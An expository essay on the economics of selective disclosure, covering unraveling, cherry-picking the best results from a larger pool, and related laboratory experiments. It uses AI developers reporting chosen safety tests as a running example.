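# Selective disclosure of favorable evidence by senders who hold many results

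## Why withholding a single known fact fails

Selective disclosure means showing some true results and withholding others to leave a better impression than the full set would. Economists have studied it since the late 1970s, mostly between sellers and buyers, but it arises wherever one party holds the evidence and another has to decide. For example, a journalist chooses which events to report about a candidate, a defense lawyer chooses what to put before the court, and an AI developer chooses which of its tests to publish.

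Suppose a developer publishes the results of three safety tests on a new model. All three went well, and anyone with access to the model could repeat them and get the same scores. If the developer ran only those three tests, readers can take the results at face value. If it ran sixty and published the best three, the same scores are much weaker evidence, because even a fairly unsafe model will usually do well on a few tests out of sixty. The published document could be identical in both cases.

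People who work on AI evaluation know about this problem. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting evaluations, lists "file-drawer" risks, meaning unreported evaluations, and has an entry for tests that a developer ran on earlier versions of a model but did not report. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of markets for AI systems, describes suppliers' commercial incentive to promote favorable benchmarks and under-report limitations and safety risks when there are no enforceable rules.

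A classical argument in economics concludes that a party with checkable evidence gains nothing by withholding it, because everyone else will treat its silence as bad news. The argument works well for a single fact that everyone knows the party has, but the developer with sixty tests does not satisfy all of its premises.

### The parties and what they may do

The sender holds the evidence, and the receiver sees what the sender discloses and then decides. The state is the fact the receiver wants to know, such as the quality of a product or whether a system is safe. The receiver wants a decision that fits the state, while the sender wants a favorable decision whatever the state is.

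Verifiable evidence consists of results that the sender can withhold but cannot forge. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. He can report or conceal any of them but cannot misreport one, perhaps because a demonstration would expose the lie or because the law forbids false advertising. The sender can still be vague. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a one-ounce diamond, whose seller can truthfully say that it weighs at least half an ounce, or give no weight, but cannot say that it weighs two ounces. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is not verifiable evidence, because no outsider could check what "best" means.

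The prediction in these models is an equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given the other's behavior. The receiver's beliefs follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The receiver therefore considers which senders would have sent this message and how common such senders are, and must also rule out any state in which the message would have been false.

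Milgrom added a further condition: the buyer must act in his own interest after every possible report, including reports the salesman never makes. Without it, the definition would allow a case in which the buyer resolves to ignore every report and the salesman therefore reports nothing useful, since neither gains by changing course alone. The buyer's resolve is hard to believe, because if he did receive a precise report, he would want to use it.

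### How silence unravels

Let the quality of a product be a whole number from 0 to 10, each equally likely. Only the seller knows the number, and can either prove it at no cost or stay silent. The buyer pays a price equal to the quality he expects.

If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would expect average quality and pay 5. But a seller with a product of quality 10 can receive 10 by proving its quality. Once sellers of quality 10 disclose, only those with quality between 0 and 9 remain silent, so the buyer pays a silent seller 4.5. The seller of quality 9 is now the best of those still silent and has the same reason to disclose. When that seller discloses, the buyer pays a silent seller only 4, and the seller of quality 8 discloses too.

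Disclosure continues down to quality 0. If the silent sellers are those with qualities from 0 to *m*, each earns *m*/2. This is less than *m* whenever *m* is above 0, so the best of them prefers to disclose. Only the seller of quality 0 has no reason to disclose, since that seller gets 0 either way. Buyers therefore correctly conclude that a silent seller's quality is 0.

This chain of reasoning is called unraveling. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, trace the term to a 1978 paper by Viscusi on labor markets. The steps do not have to happen one after another. At the opening price of 5, every seller from 6 upward would gain by disclosing immediately, and a seller who can follow the whole chain will act on its conclusion without waiting for the earlier steps.

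Vague statements fail in the same way. Grossman imagined a box that holds up to 100 apples, sold by someone who has counted them and is not allowed to lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer should expect an empty box.

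Grossman found that full disclosure follows even when there is a single seller with no repeat customers and no reputation to protect. He deliberately chose this case because it is harder for his argument than one with many competing sellers, where it is fairly obvious that the good ones will want to distinguish themselves from the bad. Buyers do not need past experience of what silent sellers were hiding, because they only have to work out who would profit from silence.

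Milgrom's proof reaches the same result without going down the chain, and it covers any pattern of vague or partial reports. Translated into the example, let *p*(*q*) be the price that a seller of quality *q* ends up with. Every seller has the option of proving the exact quality and collecting *q*, so in equilibrium

*p*(*q*) ≥ *q* for every *q*.

After each message, the buyer pays the average quality of the sellers who send it, so the average price across all sellers equals their average quality. If some sellers got more than their quality, others would have to get less, which the inequality rules out. So *p*(*q*) = *q* for every seller, and no seller gains from withholding information.

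Withholding fails because the receiver is skeptical and infers that whatever the sender has not shown is unfavorable. Milgrom called the equilibrium version extreme skepticism, since the buyer always settles on the least favorable reading that the report allows. Sellers who face such buyers hardly ever stay silent. This implies that a law against lying is enough, and that a law compelling disclosure would only add costs.

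### What the argument needs

Many sellers do stay silent. Dranove and Jin give the example of restaurants, which usually have not published their hygiene inspections until regulators required it. They list eight assumptions behind unraveling and describe several as strong. Some are specific to markets, such as the assumptions that consumers are alike and that competing sellers do not react to one another. For one sender, one receiver and one fact, five premises matter most.

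Withholding a fact fails only if the receiver knows that the fact exists and that the sender has it. Grossman's buyers can see how large the box is, and they know that the seller has counted the apples. If the seller might not have counted them, buyers can't tell whether a silent seller has bad news or doesn't know the number, so a seller with bad news can hide it by saying nothing.

The sender must also be able to prove the fact completely. If a jeweler's scale could only establish that a stone weighs more than half an ounce, he could not distinguish a one-ounce stone from a slightly lighter one.

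The argument assumes that disclosure costs nothing. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) explain that when disclosure is costly, a sender stays silent whenever the value of the fact, minus the cost of disclosing it, is less than what silence earns. If proof costs 2 in the example above, sellers of quality 0 to 3 can all stay silent at a price of 1.5. The seller of quality 3 would net only 1 by disclosing, while the seller of quality 4 nets 2 and discloses. These costs include lawsuits and what competitors might learn, as well as the expense of verification. But they also show that full disclosure remains a possible equilibrium as long as the cost never exceeds the value of what the sender discloses, so the common claim that any cost produces silence is an overstatement.

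Withholding is sure to fail only if the receiver can adjust its decision finely, so that slightly better news earns a slightly better response. Buyers who choose how much to pay can do this, but a policymaker with two or three options cannot. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) shows that good and middling senders can then send the same vague message. In a simple case from the paper, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the seller profits only if the buyer takes the top option, which the buyer does when expected quality is at least 3/4. Every seller above 1/2 can say only that quality is at least 1/2. The average of that group is exactly 3/4, so the buyer accepts. A seller at 0.9 would gain nothing by being more precise, and a seller at 0.6 would lose the sale. Full revelation is also an equilibrium here, so withholding is possible but not guaranteed.

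Finally, the receiver has to draw the skeptical inference. Dranove and Jin point out that consumers may not notice that a rating exists, may not understand it, or may not be suspicious of silence. They suggest that patients may go on believing their own hospital is above average when it has published nothing. Laboratory subjects also tend to be less skeptical than the theory requires.

### One fact and many results

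A sender with many results could meet the last three of these premises. Publishing another row of a table may cost almost nothing, the receiver may be able to respond to small differences in the evidence, and it may be as suspicious as Milgrom's buyer. The other two premises are harder to meet. The receiver must know what exists, and the sender must be able to prove it completely, which now means proving that it has shown everything.

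Everyone knows that a diamond has a weight, so buyers notice when a seller doesn't mention it. But if a report leaves out a fourth safety test, a reader who has never heard of that test won't notice the omission and will have nothing in particular to be skeptical about.

Asking the developer does not settle the matter either, because it can prove each result it publishes but cannot easily prove that no others exist. In the unraveling argument, the best type moves first by proving something that no worse type could prove. Here the best type is a developer that ran three tests, passed all three and published them. It would like to prove that it ran only three, but it can only assert this. A developer that ran sixty could publish the same three scores and, if it were willing to lie about something nobody can check, make the same assertion, so the unraveling cannot start.

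Milgrom states that his full-disclosure result assumes the buyer can verify the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as the product information itself. With a single known fact, this assumption is easy to miss, because proving the fact also proves that the seller has left nothing out.

Withholding also takes a different form when the sender holds many results. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, distinguish two forms using *N*, the number of results the sender holds, and *K*, the largest number it can show. The limit *K* may come from the space in a newspaper, how many results an outside party can verify, or how much a reader can take in. That last limit matters for a developer's report, which can be any length even though its readers have limited attention.

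Concealment means showing fewer results than one could. If a developer has three results and room for three but publishes only two, it has concealed one. A reader who knows the developer had three results and room for all of them can see that one is missing and assume the worst about it. When *K* equals *N*, this is the only way to withhold anything, and the unraveling argument applies directly. Selection, or cherry-picking, means filling the available space with the most favorable results from a larger pool, which becomes possible once *N* is greater than *K*. The developer with sixty results and room for three publishes three and leaves no space unfilled. Even a sender with nothing to hide would have to omit the other fifty-seven, so an omission by itself is no longer a sign of bad news. The reader needs to know how the sender chose the three, and from how many.

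Milgrom worked out one version of this, in which the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's data but knows how many pieces there are. He also mentioned the harder version, in which the number of pieces is random and nobody can verify it. He called this approach promising but did not explore it.

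## Showing the best few of a known number of results

In the version that Milgrom did work out, the salesman and the buyer both know *N* and *K*, so the buyer knows how many results he isn't being shown. This restores much of the skepticism from the unraveling argument, but that skepticism no longer produces full disclosure. How much the buyer learns depends on *N*, *K* and the kind of results the salesman holds. In some cases, the buyer learns more when the salesman has more results to choose from.

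### The model

Farina and colleagues restated Milgrom's game in a form that gives exact predictions and tested those predictions in the laboratory. The state is a number, such as 1 for a safe system and 0 for an unsafe one. The sender knows the state and holds *N* results, each with one of a finite number of grades. Given the state, the results are independent, so a safe system that has failed one test is no more likely to fail the next. The sender shows at most *K* results, and the receiver sees their grades but not which tests they came from.

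The receiver then chooses a number *a*. The sender's payoff is *a*, and the receiver's payoff is −(*a* − state)², so large errors reduce it much more than small ones. The receiver does best by choosing the expected value of the state. Because the state is either 0 or 1, *a* equals the probability the receiver assigns to the system being safe.

A higher grade must also be stronger evidence of the good state, which means that the ratio of a grade's probability in the good state to its probability in the bad state must rise with the grade. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. Milgrom proved that a higher grade makes the receiver more optimistic, whatever the receiver believed beforehand, if and only if this property holds.

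These results are noisy, unlike a diamond's weight. An unsafe system can pass every test by luck, so even showing every result does not prove the state. Farina and colleagues therefore use informativeness, the correlation between the state and the receiver's action, to measure how much the receiver learns. It would be 1 if the receiver always ended up certain of the truth, and it is close to 0 when the receiver's belief is almost unrelated to the state.

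### Why the sender shows its best results

Milgrom proved that this game has an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports his *K* most favorable results. The buyer accepts each reported result as true and assumes that every hidden result is no better than the worst reported one.

Suppose a sender has ten results graded A to D, can show only three, and shows two As and a B. The receiver can conclude that the other seven are all B or lower, because a sender with a third A would have shown it in place of the B. This sets only an upper limit on the hidden results, whereas in the unraveling argument the receiver concludes that they are the worst possible, which here would mean all Ds. If the sender shows three As, the upper limit is an A and the receiver can't rule out anything about the other seven.

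If the sender leaves a space unfilled, the receiver returns to the harsher reading. When the sender shows only two As, the receiver assumes that the other eight results are all Ds, since a sender with anything better would have shown it in the third space.

Given how the receiver reads messages, higher grades raise her belief, so the sender can do no better than to show the top *K*. When the sender does this, the receiver's assumption about the hidden results is correct.

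Other equilibria exist, and some are very uninformative. Farina and colleagues describe one in which the sender has two results and can show only one, but never shows either. The receiver keeps her initial belief and would take any result, even a good one, as a sign of the bad state, so no sender wants to show one. In the unraveling argument, the best type would break this equilibrium by proving its type, but here it can't, because a sender in the bad state could hold the same good result. By the same logic, the sender might show fewer results than there is room for. In another equilibrium, a sender in the bad state is more likely to show a good result than a sender in the good state with the same results, by just enough to make the result worthless as evidence.

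Farina and colleagues exclude these cases by requiring the receiver to respond more favorably to better evidence. Every equilibrium that meets this requirement has the same outcome as the one in which the sender shows its best *K* results. This added assumption is mild, because without it a developer could lower the public's confidence in a system by publishing a good test result.

### An easy test and a hard test

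Suppose each result is a pass or a fail, the developer shows only one result, and the receiver initially thinks the system is as likely to be safe as unsafe. A safe system passes an easy test with probability 0.8, and an unsafe system passes it with probability 0.4. For a hard test, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1. The difference between the two probabilities is 0.4 for both tests.

The developer shows a pass if it has one. On the easy test, a safe system fails all *N* attempts with probability 0.2^*N* and an unsafe one with probability 0.6^*N*. The chances that the developer can show a pass are therefore

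*s* = 1 − 0.2^*N* if the system is safe, and *u* = 1 − 0.6^*N* if it is unsafe.

For the hard test, 0.5 and 0.9 replace 0.2 and 0.6. By Bayes' rule with even starting odds, the receiver's belief that the system is safe becomes

*s* / (*s* + *u*) after a pass, and (1 − *s*) / ((1 − *s*) + (1 − *u*)) after no pass.

If *m* = (*s* + *u*)/2 is the overall chance of seeing a pass, informativeness works out as

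*I* = (*s* − *u*) / (2√(*m*(1 − *m*))).

With a single easy test, *s* is 0.8 and *u* is 0.4, so a pass raises the belief in safety from 0.5 to 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. With ten, *s* is almost exactly 1 and *u* is 0.994, so a pass leaves the belief at about 0.50.

| *N* | Easy test: belief after a pass | Easy test: belief after no pass | Easy test: informativeness | Hard test: belief after a pass | Hard test: belief after no pass | Hard test: informativeness |
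|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.50 | below 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.003 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 0.50 | below 0.001 | below 0.01 | 0.50 | below 0.001 | 0.05 |

On the easy test, the more results the developer has to choose from, the less the receiver learns. On the hard test, she learns most when the developer chooses from four results, and she still learns slightly more when there are ten than when there is only one.

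Suppose the receiver has to approve or reject the system, and approves it whenever she sees a pass. With one test of either kind, she is wrong 30% of the time. On the hard test, her error rate falls to 20% when *N* is 4 but rises to 33% when *N* is 10. On the easy test, she is wrong almost half the time when *N* is 10.

Farina and colleagues explain this pattern by two opposing effects. In the imitation effect, a larger pool gives an unsafe developer more chances to find a pass, which makes a pass weaker evidence of safety. In the revelation effect, a developer who has had more chances and still has no pass to show is more clearly unsafe.

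On the hard test the revelation effect is stronger at first. As the number of tests rises from one to four, the belief after no pass drops from 0.36 to 0.09, and more than a third of all developers still have no pass after four tests. Further tests add little, because a belief of 0.09 can't fall much further and developers without a pass become scarce. Those who remain are almost certainly unsafe, but they make up only 17% of the total when *N* is 10 and 0.3% when *N* is 50.

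The easy test has no such initial gain because its failures are more informative than its passes. One failure moves the belief from 0.5 down to 0.25, while one pass moves it up only to 0.67. On the hard test, a pass is more informative than a failure. A developer that shows its best result hides failures whenever it can, so the receiver loses most on tests where failures are more informative.

Selection doesn't fool a receiver who knows *N*. Half of the systems are safe, and her belief that a system is safe averages 0.5 across all developers at every *N*. But selection changes how much her belief differs between safe and unsafe systems. With one easy test, her belief averages 0.58 for safe systems and 0.42 for unsafe ones. With ten, both averages are almost exactly 0.50. This change hurts developers of safe systems as much as it helps developers of unsafe ones, and the receiver learns less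 about which systems are safe.

### More room and more grades

Letting the sender show more results never hurts the receiver in this model, because a receiver who sees the best three results also sees the best one. Farina and colleagues prove that informativeness rises with *K* for any fixed *N*.

How much informativeness rises depends on how hard the tests are. With ten hard tests, it is 0.46 when the developer shows one result, 0.75 for two and 0.88 for three, but only 0.90 for all ten. Three passes are strong evidence because an unsafe system has a 7% chance of passing at least three of the ten. With ten easy tests, informativeness is 0.06 for one result, 0.30 for three and 0.87 for all ten. Three passes are weaker evidence here because an unsafe system has an 83% chance of getting at least that many.

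Farina and colleagues use four grades in their predictions. In the good state, the chances of an A, B, C and D are 45%, 25%, 20% and 10%. In the bad state, they are 10%, 20%, 25% and 45%. When the sender can show one result, predicted informativeness is 0.48 with a pool of one, 0.45 with a pool of ten and 0.05 with a pool of fifty. When the sender can show three, it rises from 0.70 with a pool of three to 0.85 with a pool of ten, then falls to 0.24 with a pool of fifty.

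The revelation effect is easy to see when results have several grades. If the sender has one result and it is a B, the receiver's belief in the good state rises from 0.5 to 0.56. If the sender has ten results and the best of them is a B, the belief falls below 0.01, because a sender in the good state would almost certainly have at least one A among ten results.

However large *K* is, informativeness eventually falls toward zero as the pool grows, because the list of grades is finite and the model assumes that the top grade has some chance *q* of occurring even in the bad state. A sender in the bad state has no top grades with probability (1 − *q*)^*N*, which shrinks toward zero as *N* grows. The probability of having fewer than *K* top grades also shrinks toward zero, although it takes a larger pool. In the limit, senders in both states show *K* top grades, and the receiver learns nothing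 from them.

Making a pass-fail test harder delays the point at which an unsafe developer has a pass to show, but doesn't prevent it. If an unsafe system passes only once in a hundred attempts, 99% of unsafe developers will have a pass to show after about 460 attempts. A developer that can easily run thousands of tests could get a pass on even a very demanding one, which would be enough if it only had to show one pass.

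### When limiting the sender's choice helps

The sender's freedom to choose which results to show is a problem on the easy test but useful, up to a point, on the hard one. In *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, Fishman and Hagerty (1990) asked how much of this freedom a party should have when it can verifiably disclose only some of its information. They showed that, under certain circumstances, rules limiting the party's discretion make its disclosures more informative and so improve the decisions based on them.

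In their setting, each result has two possible values and the sender can show only one result, as with the two tests above. According to Farina and colleagues, Fishman and Hagerty had already shown that informativeness can both rise and fall as *N* grows, and given conditions under which it eventually goes to zero.

In this model, the regulator limits discretion by naming in advance a smaller set of tests from which the developer may pick. With the easy test, the best rule is to name a single test and have the developer report its result, which gives an informativeness of 0.41. With the hard test, the best rule is to name four and let the developer show whichever result it likes. Informativeness is then 0.62, compared with 0.05 when the developer can pick from all fifty tests and 0.44 when the regulator names only one.

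A regulator therefore can't assume that less discretion is always better. To set the limit well, it needs to know roughly how often safe and unsafe systems pass, and for a new kind of test, perhaps nobody knows this yet. In the hard test, though, the receiver loses only about a third of the attainable informativeness if the limit is too strict, and nearly all of it if fifty results are allowed. Whether anyone can enforce a limit on *N* is a separate question that belongs with registers and required tests.

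### When selected results beat random ones

Many measurements, unlike passes and letter grades, have no ceiling, or none that anybody reaches. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic sample selection*, asked whether the highest results from a larger pool are more or less informative than the same number of random results. An examiner faces this choice when deciding whether to set one question at random or let the candidate pick one from a list. Seeing the whole pool would be at least as good for the receiver as seeing either selection.

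They found that the answer depends on the noise, the part of a result unrelated to the true quality. In their simplest case, each score is the true quality plus a random error, and the receiver sees only the highest of *N* scores. Picking the highest raises the score, but a receiver who knows *N* knows the average increase and can subtract it. The answer therefore depends on whether the error in the highest score is more or less spread out than the error in a randomly chosen one.

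The dividing line is the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long upper tail that statisticians use for extreme events such as floods. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the error is at most *x*. The highest of *N* independent errors is at most *x* only if all of them are, which has probability *F*(*x*)^*N*. For the Gumbel distribution, *F*(*x*) = exp(−exp(−*x*)), and so

*F*(*x*)^*N* = exp(−*N* exp(−*x*)) = *F*(*x* − log *N*).

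The highest of *N* errors has the same distribution as a single error, shifted up by log *N*. With ten results, the shift is 2.3 units. The receiver subtracts this and is then as well informed as she would be with one randomly chosen score.

When errors are normally distributed, selection helps the receiver. If a single error has a standard deviation of 1, the highest of ten is 1.54 higher on average but has a standard deviation of only 0.59. Once the receiver subtracts the 1.54, she has a more precise measurement than a random score would have given her.

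Selection makes the reported result less precise when errors are exponential, meaning they are never negative, usually small, and occasionally large. If a single error has a standard deviation of 1, the highest of ten has a standard deviation of about 1.24.

The reason is clearer when the receiver only has to tell a system of quality 1 from one of quality 0. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, a score of 3 is about 12 times as likely to come from the better system and a score of 4 about 33 times as likely, so higher scores are stronger evidence of quality. With exponential errors, every score above 1 is 2.7 times as likely to come from the better system, no matter how high it is. But a score below 1 proves that the system is the worse one, because exponential errors are never negative. Showing only the highest score hides these conclusive low scores. The easy test has the same weakness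 to a lesser degree, because its failures were more informative than its passes.

Di Tillio and colleagues give an exact condition for the case of one displayed score. For any decision in which the receiver wants to act more favorably when quality is higher, a larger pool always helps if the curve log(−log *F*) bends downward throughout, and always hurts if it bends upward throughout. For the Gumbel distribution the curve is the straight line −*x*, so the size of the pool makes no difference. Their sufficient condition for several displayed scores is somewhat stricter, but selection still helps with normal errors and hurts with exponential errors.

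With normal errors, the gain can be large enough to make up for seeing fewer results. In one of their examples, the receiver grades a student pass or fail. If *n* is at least 2, she does better with the best *n* − 1 of *n* + 2 results than with all the results from a set of *n*. For instance, the best of four scores helps her slightly more than two random ones.

They also showed that a sender who wants a favorable decision has reason to pick the highest scores. Doing so is an equilibrium, but the result also holds under weaker assumptions that don't require the sender and receiver to settle on one equilibrium among many. The sender only has to expect the receiver to respond more favorably to higher scores, and the receiver only has to know that the sender expects this and acts on it.

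As the pool grows without limit, the receiver's information depends on how the scores are distributed. With normal errors, the information becomes complete, because the error in the highest score becomes almost perfectly predictable. The same is true of errors with a fixed upper bound, since the highest score will be close to the true quality plus that bound. With exponential errors, the information declines to a fixed level above zero, and with a finite list of grades, as in a pass-fail test, it declines to zero.

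These differences come from the far upper tail of the errors, which is a reason for caution in applying the favorable results. Di Tillio and colleagues point out that a distribution with an exponential upper tail does not lead to full information in the limit, but distributions arbitrarily close to it do. Nobody is likely to know the extreme tail of a real test's errors well enough to tell such cases apart. A score that tops out at 100% will also behave like a letter grade once the sender has enough attempts to reach the maximum, whatever shape the errors have lower down.

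Their favorable finding also applies only to showing the highest results, and other ways of leaving out bad news can do harm even when the errors are normal. Suppose the receiver sees a random score from among those above a fixed cutoff. This moves the score upward, as picking the maximum does, but Di Tillio and colleagues show that with normal errors, raising the cutoff makes the score less informative. So their finding may cover a researcher who reports the best of ten results, but it doesn't extend to a journal that prints any result above a threshold, though both leave out low results.

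### What depends on knowing *N*

Every calculation in this section, including the receiver's, uses *N*. After a pass on the easy test, the correct probability that the system is safe is 0.67 if the developer ran one test and 0.50 if it ran ten. A receiver who assumes the developer ran one test when it ran ten will assign a 0.67 probability of safety to 99.4% of unsafe systems.

The opposite mistake, overestimating how many tests a developer ran, is unfair to developers who ran few. Suppose a developer runs a single easy test on a safe system and the system fails, which happens one time in five. A receiver who knows there was only one test should put the chance of safety at 0.25. A receiver who thinks the developer ran ten tests will conclude that all ten failed, and will put the chance at about 1 in 59,000.

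The benefits of selection depend especially on the receiver knowing *N*. On the hard test, they come from the revelation effect, which works only if the receiver knows that a developer without a pass had four chances to get one. With normal errors, they come from subtracting the right amount for the size of the pool. In the Gumbel case, where selection makes no difference to a receiver who knows *N*, Di Tillio and colleagues note that any uncertainty about *N* leaves her strictly worse off, because she no longer knows how much to subtract. Where selection helps, a little uncertainty does not remove the benefit, but more tends to do harm. They leave a full account as an open problem.

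They also considered a receiver who doesn't suspect selection. The sender shows her the better of two scores, but she approves the system if that score is above a cutoff that would be right for one random score. If *F* is now the chance that a single score from a given system falls below her cutoff, selection raises the chance of approval from 1 − *F* to 1 − *F*², an increase of *F*(1 − *F*). When the errors are symmetric and the receiver starts out indifferent between approving and rejecting, *F* for the good system equals 1 − *F* for the bad one. The increase is then the same for both, so the extra correct approvals exactly offset the extra mistaken ones. A receiver who was leaning slightly toward rejection even gains from being misled, because the selected score corrects some of her excessive rejections. But this depends on the pool being small. As it grows, she approves nearly everything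 and does no better than if she approved every system without looking at a score.

Farina and colleagues acknowledge that in many real settings the sender knows *N* and the receiver does not. They let both sides know *N* so that, in their experiment, they would not confuse wrong guesses about *N* with a failure to allow for selection. They also studied an extension with two states and pass-fail results, in which the sender could show only one result, *N* varied at random, and only the sender knew it. Their main predictions about larger and smaller pools still held.

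## Omissions the receiver can see and omissions it cannot

Senders rarely say how many results they hold, but the receiver can sometimes work it out from the kind of evidence. Suppose a shopper comparing portable heaters expects each maker to give a price, a weight and a fire-safety rating. If one maker leaves out the rating, she can see that it is missing, so the unraveling argument applies separately to each kind of information.

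The maker might also quote three satisfied customers. These quotations leave no visible gap, because there is no set number of customer reviews.

Dye and Finn (2007), in *Equilibrium Voluntary Disclosures when Firms Possess Random Multi-Dimensional Private Information*, model a seller who holds a random number of pieces of information about an asset. Buyers know that he always has at least one. He can't make false statements, but he can disclose any number of pieces at no cost. If buyers know how many pieces he has, and so can see any omission, he discloses all of them. If they don't, he sometimes discloses nothing, even though what he withholds is not the worst information he could have had. Buyers know that a silent seller is hiding something, but this doesn't force him to disclose it, because no seller can prove that he has shown everything.

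### Two cases that look like something else

A report can include every expected heading and still omit many results. Suppose a developer reports on three different safety tests, each under its own heading and with the same pass rates as the easy test in the previous section. If the developer runs each test once, three passes should raise a reader's probability that the system is safe from 0.5 to 0.89. If it runs each test ten times and reports only the best run, 98% of unsafe systems will also show three passes (treating all runs as independent), and the reader's probability should stay very close to 0.5.

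Neither report has a blank in it, so checking for missing headings doesn't help the reader. The second report looks like the heater's price and weight, but its evidence is more like the customer quotations.

The opposite problem arises when the missing evidence is one definite fact that the receiver has never thought to ask for. Suppose shoppers don't know that some heaters give off harmful fumes, so they don't notice when the emissions figure is missing. A maker with a good figure has a reason to advertise it, and shoppers can then look for the figure on other heaters. If every maker's figure is bad, none of them will mention it, and shoppers won't notice the omission until somebody else brings up emissions. A general suspicion that something is missing doesn't help much, because it counts against every heater about equally.

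An expert who knows the usual tests can see an obvious gap in a document where a newcomer sees none.

### What one disclosed result implies about a missing one

An omission the receiver can see is still ambiguous if the sender might have no result to report. When the receiver expects two results and sees only one, it can use that one to interpret the other's absence. Accounting researchers have studied this with a manager who may hold two signals about a firm's value. *Information quality and correlated signals* (Kirschenheiter, 1997) assumes that disclosure is costly, so the manager may withhold a signal because disclosing it isn't worth the expense. *Selective disclosures in the presence of uncertainty about information endowment* (Pae, 2005) assumes instead that investors don't know whether the manager has learned both signals.

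Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Not Only What But also When*, extended Pae's setting to two periods, and their formulas show how the inference works. The firm's value is normally distributed around zero with variance σ². Each signal equals the value plus an independent error with variance *e*². If the manager discloses both signals, *x* and *y*, investors set the price at

*b*(*x* + *y*), where *b* = σ² / (2σ² + *e*²).

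If a manager discloses only *x*, investors replace *y* with their best estimate, *h*, and the price is *b*(*x* + *h*). A manager who has shown *x* will therefore show *y* only if it is above *h*. Investors allow for this, so *h* has to be the average of *y* over managers who never learned a second signal and managers who are hiding one below *h*.

In a single-period example, both variances are 1 and the manager learns each signal with probability one half. If he discloses *x* = 1 and investors know that he has no other signal, they expect *y* to be 0.5 and set a price of 0.50. If they don't know this, they allow for the possibility that he is hiding a bad *y* and lower their estimate to 0.16 and the price to 0.39. This discount for the missing signal is much smaller than it would be if investors assumed the worst.

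The size of *h* also depends on what the manager has disclosed. Both signals measure the same firm, so a better *x* makes investors more optimistic about *y*. If *x* is 2, their estimate of a missing *y* is 0.66. A manager with a *y* of 0.4 would therefore disclose it if *x* is 1 but hide it if *x* is 2, because disclosing it in the second case would lower the price from 0.89 to 0.80.

In the two-period version, the manager may learn each signal in either period, and the date of disclosure also matters. Guttman and colleagues prove that if the manager has disclosed only one signal by the end, the price is at least as high when he disclosed it late as when he disclosed it early. One might expect the opposite, because a manager who comes forward quickly seems less likely to be hiding something.

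Investors learn more about what the manager could still be hiding when he discloses *x* late. He may have learned *x* only in the second period, in which case he would have disclosed a fairly good *y* in the first if he had known it. Investors can therefore rule out some values of *y*. He would now disclose any *y* above their current estimate, so the values they rule out are all below it, and ruling them out raises the estimate.

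### An experiment with one number or two

These models assume that investors make the inference correctly. Farina and Leccese (2025) tested in *Hiding a Flaw?* whether a second heading makes people more skeptical about a blank. They recruited 120 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in 2022 and assigned 60 to each of two games, with half of each group as senders and half as receivers.

In the first game, the sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either disclosed it or sent nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. In the second game, the sender had two such numbers, drawn independently, and could disclose both, either one or neither. The receiver guessed both, and one of the two, chosen at random, determined the payoffs. If the sender withheld a number, the receiver saw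 "No message" in its place and so could tell that it had been withheld.

Subjects kept the same role for 50 rounds, with a new random partner each time, and didn't learn their earnings until the end. In the last 20 rounds, they also stated their beliefs, and accurate answers improved their chance of a prize. Senders estimated how likely a receiver was to make each guess after a given message, and receivers estimated how likely each secret number was. The questions were about another pair's message, so senders couldn't make them easier by changing what they disclosed.

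In theory, the second number shouldn't increase disclosure. Full disclosure is an equilibrium of both games. The two-number game also has an equilibrium in which senders with low pairs, such as 1 and 3, withhold both numbers, and the receiver guesses 2 for each. If such a sender disclosed only the 3, the receiver would guess 1 for the other number instead of 2. No sender in either equilibrium discloses one number and hides another above 1.

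Senders disclosed their numbers at these rates:

| Secret number | One-number game | Two-number game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 15.7% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 51.2% |
| 3 | 72.5% | 76.9% |
| 4 | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| 5 | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| All | 57.2% | 65.0% |

The increase came from disclosure of bad news. Senders disclosed 1s and 2s 16.5% of the time in the one-number game and 33.4% of the time in the two-number game. The evidence is stronger for 2s than for 1s, where the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Disclosure rates for 3, 4 and 5 didn't differ significantly between the games.

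Even so, senders with two numbers disclosed everything less often, in 47% of rounds compared with 57%. They disclosed exactly one number in 37% of rounds. In 78% of those cases the disclosed number was strictly higher than the hidden one, and in about half of them the hidden number was above 1, which the theory rules out. They were also less likely to disclose a 2 or a 3 when the other number was a 1.

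Senders' stated beliefs help explain why they disclosed more. If they disclosed nothing, they expected an average guess of 1.98 in the one-number game and 1.97 in the two-number game. If they disclosed one number and hid the other, they expected a guess of only 1.75 for the hidden one. They thought a blank next to a disclosed number would look more suspicious than two blanks.

Receivers didn't react this way. Their guesses for a hidden number averaged 2.25 in the one-number game and 2.58 in the two-number game. The hidden numbers averaged 1.79 in the first game and between 1.8 and 1.9 in the second. In the two-number game, receivers guessed about the same whether one number was missing or both were. Their stated beliefs put the average hidden number at 1.99 in the one-number game, 2.36 when both of two were missing and 2.44 when only one was, and the last two figures don't differ significantly.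 Even when the sender had disclosed one number, receivers thought there was a substantial probability that the hidden one was higher. Farina and Leccese conclude that receivers treated the two disclosure decisions as unrelated, even though the same sender had made both.

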